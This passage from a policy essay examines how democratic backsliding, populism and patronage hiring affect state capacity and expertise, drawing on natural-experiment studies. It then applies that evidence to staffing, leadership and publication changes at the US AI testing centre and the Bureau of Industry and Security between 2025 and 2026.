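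Their explanation is that officials work well when somebody holds them to account. A dictator can sometimes do this from above, and citizens can do it from below, for instance through elections and a free press. A half-democratic state may have too little of either. If the curve also applies to countries becoming less democratic, a full democracy that backslides loses capacity quickly at first, and could recover only part of the loss by becoming a full dictatorship.

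But Bäck and Hadenius studied democratisation, and a backsliding democracy starts with trained staff and a working tax office that a new democracy may never have had. The theory behind the curve is also open to dispute. Leipziger (2016), in *Democracy and State Capacity Revisited*, examined it critically and proposed three ways democracy might improve administration.

### Populist leaders and national income

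Many of the leaders who weaken courts and elections are populists, meaning they divide society into the true people and a corrupt elite and claim that they alone represent the people. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 in a sample of 60 large countries. They compared each case with a "doppelgänger", a mix of countries without a populist leader, weighted to match the real country's national income over the 15 years before the populist took office. Any gap in income that opened afterwards is their estimate of the populist's effect.

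After 15 years, income per person was about 10 percent lower than in the doppelgänger. When Funke and colleagues repeated the analysis as if each populist had taken office five years earlier, no gap appeared before the actual date, which makes it less likely that they were measuring a decline already under way. Scores for judicial independence, fair elections and press freedom also fell 5 to 15 points below the doppelgänger's within ten years, a drop that Funke and colleagues compare to the difference between Norway and Colombia.

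National income is only a rough guide to state capacity. A rich country that is a tenth poorer than it might have been can still pay several hundred AI specialists, if its leaders want them. There were also exceptions to the average. Hungary, Poland and Israel were all growing solidly under populist governments when the paper came out. Economies did no worse under populists than under other leaders for the first three years, so someone who expects transformative AI by 2029 should expect little economic damage from a leader who took office in 2025. The institutional scores begin to fall soon after a populist takes office, so the checks on the leader weaken before the economy does.

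### Experts in Italian town halls

*A Costly Commitment*, a study of local government by Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, gives more direct evidence about expertise. They collected data on more than 8,000 Italian municipalities from 1998 to 2020 and compared places where a populist candidate for mayor barely won with places where one barely lost. Because these elections were so close, the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

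| Outcome | Average where a populist ran | Effect of electing the populist |
|---|---|---|
| Public contracts that go over cost | 9% | +5.3 points |
| Yearly turnover of senior managers | 23% | +13 points |
| Senior managers with a degree | 44% | −13.1 points |

Forced departures drove the rise in turnover. Bellodi and colleagues argue that populists win distrustful voters with simple promises that are easy to check, such as stopping all immigration. An expert who warns that a promise is unworkable then becomes an obstacle, so the mayor brings in someone more obliging. A national leader who had promised to win the AI race no matter what would have a similar reason to remove officials who called for delay.

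Only 15 percent of Italian municipalities have senior managers, and the median number among those is four, so a fall of 13 points means about one fewer graduate for every two of these municipalities. Populist mayors were also less likely to be incumbents, and any new mayor might bring in new managers. Bellodi and colleagues examine that possibility separately. They also found a rise in municipal debt, but it largely disappeared under other reasonable choices of method.

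These mayors lost their experts without rigging an election or defying a court, so populism can reduce a government's expertise even where democracy is intact. A leader who respects expert staff might also weaken democracy without losing them. Job protection probably matters too. Italian mayors can appoint managers on temporary contracts, whereas ordinary municipal employees usually win permanent posts through open competitions.

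### Democracy and growth

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, counted 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it in 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries that became democracies had about 20 percent higher income per person 25 years later than if they had not.

Earlier researchers often found no effect, or a negative one. Acemoglu and colleagues think this may be because dictatorships tend to fall during economic slumps, so a new democracy starts out poor and looks like a failure. They corrected for this in three ways, by controlling for each country's recent income, by giving more weight to countries whose recent history made them comparable, and by using regional waves of democratisation to predict when a country would change. The three methods gave estimates between 20 and 25 percent. Democracies seemed to gain mainly by investing more,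 providing better schooling and health care, and suffering less unrest.

If losing democracy undid this gain, a country would end up about 17 percent poorer after 25 years. But Acemoglu and colleagues classify each country as either democratic or not, and count even "partially free" countries as democracies if those countries meet a second test. A country could weaken its courts considerably and still count as a democracy, so the result is little evidence about partial decline. The effect is also slow. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years and only a little richer after 10 to 15. This makes the result weak evidence about AI for people with short timelines.

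### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest recent example of a fast crisis in which governments needed expert advice. Autocracies seemed to do better at first. Cheibub and colleagues found that democracies waited for more deaths before they imposed lockdowns, and other researchers found higher death rates in democracies. *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, pointed out the puzzling fact that the countries with the weakest state institutions had recorded less infection and fewer deaths on average.

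Official figures are a poor basis for either comparison. Good estimates put deaths in Wuhan early in the pandemic at up to three times the official count, and Turkmenistan's government had reported no cases almost two years into it. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, therefore used excess mortality, which is the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They compared it with official COVID-19 deaths in up to 175 countries.

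They found that democracies reported many more deaths mainly because autocracies left so many out. Suppose a democracy has 200 deaths per 100,000 people and reports 90 percent of them, while an autocracy has 300 and reports 30 percent. The official figures are then 180 and 90, and the country that did worse appears to have done twice as well. (These numbers are invented.)

Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear overall difference in actual deaths between democracies and autocracies, but among high-capacity states, democracies had fewer deaths. Higher capacity was associated with fewer deaths and more accurate reporting, especially in democracies. Knutsen and Kolvani reason that an accurate count requires both the ability to register deaths and the willingness to publish them. If a government has a 90 percent chance of having each, it has an 81 percent chance of having both. If only one of these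 chances drops to 40 percent, because the government is either incompetent or secretive, the chance of having both drops to 36 percent.

Excess mortality is an imperfect measure too. It includes deaths from other causes, such as delayed treatment, and Knutsen and Kolvani warn against relying on the estimate for any single country. Researchers disagree about how much state capacity mattered. A study in the *Lancet* found that trust in other people and in government had a clear effect and state capacity only a small one. A reanalysis from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, also found that trust mattered, but it found a larger role for state capacity.

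Researchers could expose false COVID-19 figures because deaths are hard to hide. Even where institutions are weak, many independent registers record each death, so faking the total would take a lot of coordination, according to a Cato Institute research brief. AI has no equivalent of excess mortality data that outsiders could use to check whether a ministry is concealing a model's failed safety test.

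### The case for capable autocracies

People who think an autocracy could govern AI better usually have China in mind. Workers in Wuhan began building a hospital on 24 January 2020, and it was due to open ten days later. The columnist Thomas Friedman argued in 2009 that a one-party government run by reasonably enlightened people can "just impose" necessary but politically difficult policies. Restraining a profitable new technology could well be such a policy.

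China has also regulated AI for years. Since March 2022 its internet regulator has required large platforms to file details in a national registry of any recommendation system that could affect public opinion, and to update the entry when the system changes. Later rules for generative AI require identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. In October 2026 the government proposed new export controls on AI. A government that doesn't have to win votes or survive lawsuits could put such rules into force while a democracy was still holding hearings. If time is short, that speed might outweigh many faults.

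China's rules show that it can regulate AI, but they are weaker evidence that it will prevent catastrophes. The registry covers systems that might influence opinion or mobilise people, which threaten the Communist Party more than humanity. Democracies can also impose export controls, as the United States already does on advanced chips.

Autocracies also have trouble getting honest information. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a "calibration dilemma" for rulers who use AI to find opponents. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 real plotters. A sensitive system might catch 90 of them but wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter setting might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss half the plotters. Better engineering can improve this trade-off, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it can't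 eliminate the dilemma, because real threats are rare and people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

Local officials in China make matters worse because the central government judges them on stability, which gives them good reason to manipulate the measures it uses. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the result is a cycle of harsh enforcement followed by sudden retreat. Local officials enforced strict COVID-19 controls for nearly three years. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

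The article is about repression, so it bears only indirectly on AI safety. But an official whose career depends on having no accidents has the same motive to hide an AI accident as to hide a protest, and an autocracy has no free press or independent court to uncover it. Companies in democracies hide things too, but a journalist or a judge is more likely to find out.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, likewise dispute the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because they can use it without oversight. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that rulers still need people to act on what surveillance finds, and those people may shirk or disobey. This limit may not last, because more advanced AI could replace many of them.

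### Which kind of state a backsliding democracy becomes

Even if China governs AI well, a democracy would not acquire China's system of government by weakening its courts. Neither China nor Singapore built its administration by dismantling an established democracy. Of the 51 populists in Funke and colleagues' study, only eight became full dictators, most of them long ago. The others generally kept holding elections, though these were often unfair. Their countries therefore tended to end up between democracy and dictatorship, where Bäck and Hadenius's theory predicts that neither rulers nor citizens firmly control officials.

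Outcomes vary widely. Venezuela had one of the largest falls in state capacity between 1975 and 2015, along with Somalia, Syria and Libya. Hungary and Poland had nothing like Venezuela's economic collapse. Most countries that scored highly on Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity in 1975 still did in 2015, which suggests that a rich state's general competence is hard to destroy.

A rich democracy that backslides will therefore probably become somewhat weaker, but it will still collect taxes and run an army. It is more likely to lose officials who tell leaders what they don't want to hear, as in the Italian town halls. For AI, that loss could be serious even if the country's overall capacity hardly changes, because few people know how to judge whether an advanced model is safe.

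### What country averages miss

Weak government can cause backsliding as well as result from it. Voters who get poor services may turn to a leader who promises to sweep the old institutions away, in which case capacity might have fallen under any leader. Funke and colleagues found that a banking crisis raises the probability of a populist taking power by more than 40 percentage points. The doppelgängers they used for comparison had similar histories of crisis, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

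The same difficulty affects research on state capacity. Teorell's *Triggered or Overwhelmed?* outlines several competing accounts, including one in which a strong state must exist before democracy can survive and another in which competition for votes creates demand for a stronger state. Wang and Xu's *Awakening Leviathan* (2018) challenges the view that countries should build a strong state before introducing democracy. If strong states sustain democracy more than democracy strengthens states, the correlation between them exaggerates how much capacity a backsliding country will lose.

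Few of the cases resemble the countries where companies are developing the most powerful AI. Funke and colleagues' income data end in 2019, so they lack a full 15-year record for any leader who took office after 2004, including Viktor Orbán, Poland's Law and Justice party and Donald Trump. Funke and colleagues call the economic effect of Trump's first years an open question. An average over 175 countries also gives Malawi as much weight as the United States.

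Advanced AI has no close historical precedent. Thousands of ordinary offices affect a country's income or its deaths in a pandemic, whereas control over advanced AI may depend on one or two small agencies. In the past, leaders who drove out their experts usually had to manage with less competent people. Once AI can do the experts' work, democratic backsliding could produce capable autocracies, which it has seldom done so far.

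## Natural experiments: what happens when civil services are politicised

Countries that fill public posts by loyalty differ from other countries in wealth, history and much else, so comparing averages can't show how much harm the hiring itself does. Natural experiments come closer. In these, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a new law or a very close election, causes similar people or places to be treated differently almost by chance, so any gap that then opens between them is probably an effect of that event. The study of populist mayors in Italy was one example, and others have examined what happens when politicians control who gets, keeps and loses public jobs.

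### Colonial governors with friends in London

Until 1930 the British minister for the colonies could choose governors at his own discretion. Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, collected records on all 456 governors who served in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if the two men shared ancestors, belonged to the same group, such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university.

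Governors served six-year terms, but ministers lasted only about three years on average. A governor who began his term under a stranger could therefore end up serving under a cousin after an election or cabinet reshuffle in London. This allowed Xu to compare the same governor with and without a connection to the minister.

Governors earned 10 percent more while they were connected to the minister, because ministers moved them to better-paid colonies. While connected, a governor in the same post raised 4 percent less revenue a year. Connected governors also granted more exemptions from trade taxes, and investment fell. Talent can't explain the drop, because the comparison follows the same governor throughout. Weaker effort is a more likely explanation. A minister in London knew little about a distant colony except what its governor told him, and the minister's main means of control was dismissal,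 which a friend or relative had less reason to fear.

An independent board took over the appointments in 1930, and both gaps disappeared. The Great Depression began at about the same time, but it hit connected and unconnected governors alike, so it doesn't obviously explain why they started to perform equally well.

The damage already done seems to have lasted much longer. Xu estimates that each extra year under a connected governor before 1930 lowered a country's tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7 percent of national income, but that such years after 1930 had no such effect. This estimate is less secure than the 4 percent figure because it compares different countries over a very long period. Xu attributes the lower revenue to old exemptions and poorly designed tax systems that persisted. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu adds that limits on patronage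 could matter most for senior posts that influence long-term decisions.

### Jobs and schools in Brazil

Brazilian towns hire about 70 percent of their staff through competitive exams, and mayors have considerable freedom over the rest. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) follows about two million local candidates and campaign donors, comparing those who had backed a narrowly elected mayor with those who had backed the runner-up. Backing the winner raised the chance of holding a public job from 22.5 to 33 percent, an increase of almost half. Exams limited this favouritism but did not end it. The chance more than doubled for posts that mayors can fill without an exam and rose by 21 percent for posts that require one.

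The mayors seem to have hired supporters more as a reward for their help than because they shared the mayors' aims. Supporters who had recently switched parties gained nearly as much as loyal ones, and supporters of the same party in neighbouring towns gained almost nothing. When a party lost the next election, its supporters tended to lose their jobs.

Less competent supporters gained more. For jobs that require a university degree, backing the winner raised the chance of being hired by 6.9 percentage points for people without a degree and 5.4 points for people with one. Supporters who had earned less in private jobs also benefited more. Colonnelli and colleagues note that another study, of ordinary party members, found no significant evidence of worse selection. The problem may be greatest among candidates and donors, to whom mayors owe the most.

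In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) measured how a public service changes when politicians replace its staff. They compared Brazilian towns where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office in 2008 or 2012 with towns where the incumbent party narrowly kept it. Mayors control about two thirds of primary schools. State, federal and private schools in the same towns, which mayors don't control, serve as a check because a local recession or crime wave would affect them too.

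| Effect of a new party, one year later | Schools the mayor controls | Other local schools |
|---|---|---|
| Headmasters new to the school | +28 points | No change |
| Teachers new to the school | +11 points | +1 point, not statistically significant |
| Fourth-grade test scores | −0.08 standard deviations | No significant fall |

A fall of 0.08 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. Eighth-graders' scores fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The effect was similar whether the winning party was on the left or right, and the towns didn't cut education spending. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication by other researchers, reproduced the main results.

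The new headmasters had 1.8 years less experience in the role, and the share of teachers with a degree fell by 7.3 points. But Akhtari and colleagues calculate that these differences explain less than 0.02 of the 0.05 to 0.08 fall in test scores. Much of the rest may come from disruption. Headmasters in the affected schools reported fewer staff meetings, less coordination of the curriculum and more textbooks arriving late. Replacing one qualified person with another can therefore do damage even if their qualifications are equal.

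Most of the headmasters were replaced within a year of the election. Scores still looked lower three years afterwards, as the next election approached, but the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

### What the Pendleton Act changed

For much of the nineteenth century, American presidents rewarded supporters with federal jobs. In 1881 Charles Guiteau assassinated President James Garfield, who he felt owed him a post. According to the American Economic Association, reformers used Guiteau's motive to push for change, and the Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced exams for some federal jobs and protected the people who held them from political interference.

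The law reached city post offices in two waves, so *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) could compare changes at reformed offices with changes at offices the law hadn't yet reached. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive. The gains were largest in election years, when the incentive to replace staff at unreformed offices was strongest. An earlier version of the paper also found lower unit costs, more mail handled per worker and a stronger link between merit and keeping one's job.

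Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found a more disappointing result from the same law, which required exams for some employees in the largest customs districts. Those employees had better professional backgrounds and stayed longer, but the districts didn't become significantly more cost-effective at collecting revenue. Moreira and Pérez give two reasons. Districts hired more people into jobs that the exams didn't cover, which distorted their structure, and politicians still chose the top managers, who seem to have mattered for performance. Protecting experts' jobs may therefore achieve little if their boss is still a patronage appointee.

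Reform was also slow. Government Executive (2022) reports that the Act first covered only 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees. Patronage jobs then rose from 118,000 in 1883 to 150,000 in 1901, because the government was growing faster than the merit system. In Britain, an 1854 report led to competitive exams for the home civil service, but ministers kept patronage over colonial governors for another 76 years. Restoring a merit system that people remember may be faster than building the first one, but none of these studies measures that.

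### American job losses and job protection since 2025

The system that grew out of the Pendleton Act still kept party politics out of most federal jobs in recent decades. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. New presidents replaced many political appointees, but the share of Democrats in the career civil service hardly changed.

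The government has cut its staff sharply since January 2025, according to figures Pew Research Center compiled from official personnel data. The figures exclude transfers between agencies.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees in December | 2,312,301 | 2,074,649 |
| New hires | 263,433 | 116,912 |
| Departures | 192,562 | 348,219 |

The US federal workforce shrank by about 10 percent in a year. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, counted a loss of nearly 256,000 people, or more than 11 percent, across 22 large agencies between December 2024 and January 2026. In *Workforce Changes* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal staffing, reports a net loss of 258,108 people from 20 January 2025 to September 2026, although some military data for September are missing. The two counts don't cover exactly the same agencies, but they suggest nearly all the shrinkage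 happened in 2025. OPM also reports that 141,084 people accepted deferred resignation, an offer of several months' paid leave in return for quitting.

These totals show that the government was replacing only about one departure in three. They don't show which skills it lost, and a smaller civil service isn't necessarily a politicised one. The government also has few young staff to train as successors. In January 2026, 7.9 percent of federal employees were under 30, compared with 19.4 percent of the American labour force in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026).

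Changes to job protection bear more directly on politicisation. In February 2026 OPM issued a rule for a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, which covers career posts that influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that employees in this category have different rights to notice and appeal if an agency suspends or removes them. OPM (2026) says that agencies themselves will enforce the bans on political discrimination and whistleblower retaliation for these employees. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate body, enforces those bans for other staff.

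On 3 June President Trump moved the first posts into Schedule Policy/Career. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) reports that the order made about 8,000 people removable at will, far fewer than the 50,000 the administration had originally expected. OPM's director said 97 percent of the posts were at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. Wagner (2026) cautions that the official list relies on internal codes, which makes these numbers hard to check. Bednar expects the administration to add more posts if it wins the lawsuits against the policy.

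The administration has also dismissed some career staff by claiming that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, overrides their job protection. A federal judge rejected that claim in October, according to Wagner's *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (2026). A full appeals court had already agreed in June to hear another challenge, which such courts usually do only for their most important cases, according to Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026). The courts have therefore not yet settled how much protection career staff have.

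### The argument for political control

Voters elect a president but not the officials who work under one, so if those officials can block a programme that won an election, the people who voted for it have been cheated. The June order makes this argument when it calls easier removal "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026) reports that the rule behind the order cites "policy resistance" as a significant problem. OPM also argues in the rule that agencies need a practical way to remove staff who are corrupt or let partisanship into their work.

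Civil servants do sometimes resist. Spenkuch and colleagues cite press reports that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency refused to carry out deregulation during Trump's first term and leaked confidential information. It is uncertain how common this is. A review of research in the Democracy Reform Primer Series concludes that officials do use their discretion, but that it isn't clear this systematically disadvantages presidents.

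The best evidence that political alignment affects performance comes from the second half of Spenkuch and colleagues' paper. They studied more than 15,000 officers who manage government contracts, and compared each officer's results when their own party held the White House with their results when it didn't. Cost overruns were about 6 percent larger on average under the other party. The increase was about 1 percent of a contract's initial value, or $100,000 on a $10 million contract. It was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where an officer's effort matters most, and appeared both when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama.

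Officers' workloads and types of contract didn't change with the party in power. In a large staff survey, federal employees reported more effort and a stronger sense of shared mission when their party held the presidency. Spenkuch and colleagues conclude that a civil service insulated from politics "does come with a cost".

That cost doesn't show that a president would gain by replacing the officers, because everyone in the comparison kept their job and their experience. A replacement might care more about the president's programme but know less about contracts, and replacing staff in Brazil's schools clearly did harm. Akhtari and colleagues accept that political control can help leaders and senior officials work together, but find it harder to see why it would help with teachers and headmasters.

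Loyal managers don't seem to run programmes better either. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) compared official management scores for 1,016 federal programmes under George W. Bush. Programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career staff. The Wilson Quarterly reports that they scored 9 to 13 points lower than programmes under nonpolitical managers, when the average score was 67, and that managers with earlier experience in the agency tended to do better. Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* had already found lower scores under politically appointed bureau chiefs. Neither study is a natural experiment, since presidents choose where to send appointees and may have sent loyalists to programmes that were already weak.

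The accountability argument is therefore strongest for the few senior people who make policy, and weakest for technical staff. The June order mostly fits this distinction because most of the posts it covers are senior and many are supervisory. But Bednar found that it also covers epidemiologists and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it isn't clear what policy, if any, they make.

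Political control could also make officials less candid. An elected government is entitled to decide that a risk is worth taking, but it needs an honest estimate of the risk to decide well. An official has an incentive to soften bad news if a minister can dismiss them at will and their own agency enforces the ban on retaliation. The Italian mayors did push out senior managers, but none of these studies measured the honesty of advice, so the evidence on candour is much thinner than the evidence on selection, experience and effort.

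### Would an AI testing body suffer in the same way?

No study has measured what politicisation does to a body that tests advanced AI models. The existing results come from tax collection, schools, post offices and contracts, and there are reasons to think the effects on AI oversight could be larger or smaller.

A testing body may depend on very few people. Suppose only three of its staff know how to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each has a 15 percent chance of leaving within a year, roughly the share of federal employees who left in 2025. If they decide independently, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one leaves and the body loses at least a third of this expertise. An agency with 300 such experts would lose about 45 and could plan for it. Specialists in a small team may also leave together, for instance if a respected director is dismissed,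 and AI companies can offer them better-paid work.

Poor AI testing would also be harder to notice than a cost overrun or a misdelivered letter, because a dangerous ability that a tester misses may leave no trace until somebody uses it. A minister supervising the tests would have to rely on the testers' word, much as the colonial minister relied on his governors'.

On the other hand, a government can replace ten people more easily than ten thousand. A president who cares about AI has good reason to pay for talent and to keep weak loyalists away from the work. Agencies can also sometimes reverse their losses. Government Executive reported in December 2026 that a research agency in the Education Department had rehired researchers and restored contracts, though the publication called this a "costly do-over". AI tools could take over much of the routine testing, which would make each departure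 less harmful. They would help less with the disruption that Akhtari and colleagues found in schools, because a new team still has to learn which results to trust and whom to warn.

The measured effects are mostly modest, as a defender of the swamping argument could reasonably point out. A 4 percent fall in revenue doesn't ruin a colony. But a modest effect can matter when the stakes are very large. In the earlier example, a government must complete five steps to control a dangerous model and has a 90 percent chance of completing each. If politicisation lowers its chance at one step by 4 percent, to 86.4 percent, its overall chance of success falls from 59 to 56.7 percent. If government control of this kind decides how the transition to transformative AI goes in only one case out of twenty, the chance of a good transition falls by about 0.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.1 points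 in the worked example on expected value.

The 4 percent figure comes from colonial taxes and is only an illustration. The figure for an AI testing body could be close to zero if the body rehires quickly, or many times larger if it loses the one person who would have recognised the danger.

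## Case reports: the US agencies that test AI and control chips

One small agency in the US Commerce Department tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and another, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls exports of the chips used to train them. Both lost experienced people in 2025 and 2026, and both had powerful supporters who wanted to expand them.

### A testing centre with three names

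In late 2023, under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement and technical standards. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute, though no law required them to. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a turn away from regulation. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

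No statute establishes the centre, so the department can rename it, replace its leaders or change its duties without asking Congress. Congress does fund it, with up to $10 million for 2026. That is about one eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. (The cost per person is only an illustration.)

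The centre has had trouble keeping a director. One director was appointed in April 2026 and lost the job within days. Chris Fall, who had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre temporarily. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was interim, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks.

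ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that there was still no successor in November. More seriously, it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account of that request came from two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

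The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. It said President Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. In September Trump also asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration hasn't said how it will check that they do.

### Erosion or reorganisation?

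The latest name change is ordinary reorganisation. It fits an order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Fall's departure may be ordinary too, if his post really was temporary. He had spent years managing government science, so his appointment doesn't look like patronage. The long vacancy is more worrying because Raman also runs the rest of NIST, and a permanent director would have more time and reason to plan, recruit and defend the centre's budget.

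Reporting to the White House is harder to classify. A president needs to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and a bill now before the House would let the centre's director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. But the president's staff could change or suppress an inconvenient result, and an informal arrangement makes this harder to detect because no written rule limits what the staff may ask for. The Associated Press reported fears of such interference but no actual case.

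The end of publication comes closest to erosion. There could be a good reason for it, since a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons might help an attacker. But the centre published reports before, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped. Without reports, outside scientists can't find mistakes in the tests, and the public can't tell whether the centre has become less candid or is just publishing less. A new director could reverse the policy in a day, but bringing back the people who have left would be much harder, so whether the loss lasts depends more on staffing than on the publication policy.

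### What Congress has offered

In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish the centre in law. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the department to appoint a qualified director within three months and to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget and any shortage of skilled staff. It would also authorise $20 million a year, twice the present amount, and let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. According to the committee's record of the meeting, members added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

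The bill would leave the centre weak in other ways:

- Companies would submit models for testing only if they chose to.
- The centre could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no government in the United States could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns.
- The director could decide whether to publish any evaluation.
- The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and its legal basis would expire after five years.

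The bill would therefore not have prevented the current silence. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, also thinks $20 million is too little. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year and no cap on expert hires, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman said he also wanted more than $20 million.

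The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies it covers. Its summary supports AI research at NIST generally, without singling out the centre. Like the House bill, it is a committee's recommendation, and the centre can't use it to hire anyone until Congress passes a final version.

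The centre has also gained some technical capacity. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (Alder, 2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre, and the government chose the subject. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

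DualChem shows that useful work continues without a permanent director. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers in advance, which makes the test more valuable to a government. But Scale, which sells testing services to governments, announced the results itself. A centre that relies on contractors for its tests still needs its own staff who can judge their quality.

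### The bureau that controls chips

BIS is larger and has real legal power. It licenses exports, writes the rules on which chips need a licence, and investigates smuggling. It also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that generally can't receive controlled American technology without a licence.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 530 (2024) | About 430 (April 2026) |
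| Enforcement budget | $87 million (2025) | $122 million (2026) |
| Penalties, civil and criminal | $16 million (2024) | $324 million (2025) |
| Indictments | 112 (2024) | 162 (2025) |
| Licence applications processed | Nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) | 30,500 (2025) |
| Average time per application | 38 days (fiscal 2023), 60 days (2024) | 62 days (2025) |

*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation published by TTNews in April 2026, reports that the bureau lost 101 people, or 19 percent of its staff. The losses were heavy among the people who write rules and judge applications. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in that part of the bureau had changed hands since the start of 2025. The official in charge of semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers had left, and an office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff left.

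Bloomberg's sources also said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors had rarely dealt with individual applications. The White House called this approach "nimble and hands-on" and said that the days of rubber-stamping were over. A person familiar with the bureau's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs. Bloomberg reported that the number of licences processed fell by about 25 percent, which the same person blamed partly on a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications. On these figures, the bureau processed about 12 percent fewer licences per application.

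The evidence on delay is weaker than critics suggest. In a letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the increase from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025 stark (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives 60 days for 2024. If both sets of figures are right, 22 of the 24 extra days came before Trump returned to office.

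In her letter, Warren also accuses the bureau of neglecting the Entity List. She writes that it added no companies after 9 October 2025, but later asks why it made only four additions in 2026. The bureau added 465 entries in 2023 and, according to its annual report, 142 in 2025. Warren cites a Reuters report that the government held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The government could be adding fewer companies as a bargaining choice, since the United States and China agreed a trade truce in October 2025, or because the bureau no longer has the staff to investigate shell companies. Outsiders can't tell which from the number of additions. The first would be a policy change by an elected government, while the second would be erosion.

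### More investigators, fewer rule-writers

Enforcement is the administration's best evidence that BIS has grown stronger. Penalties rose about twentyfold in a year, but a few cases account for much of the increase. One settlement, with the design-software company Cadence, made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. Without it, civil penalties would have been about $13 million, compared with $10 million the year before. Big cases also tend to take years, so earlier investigators probably deserve some of the credit. The 45 percent rise in indictments is better evidence of a general increase in activity. Those indicted range from gun smugglers to exporters of aircraft parts, but the bureau also helped bring its largest chip-smuggling case, involving $2.5 billion of servers, in March 2026.

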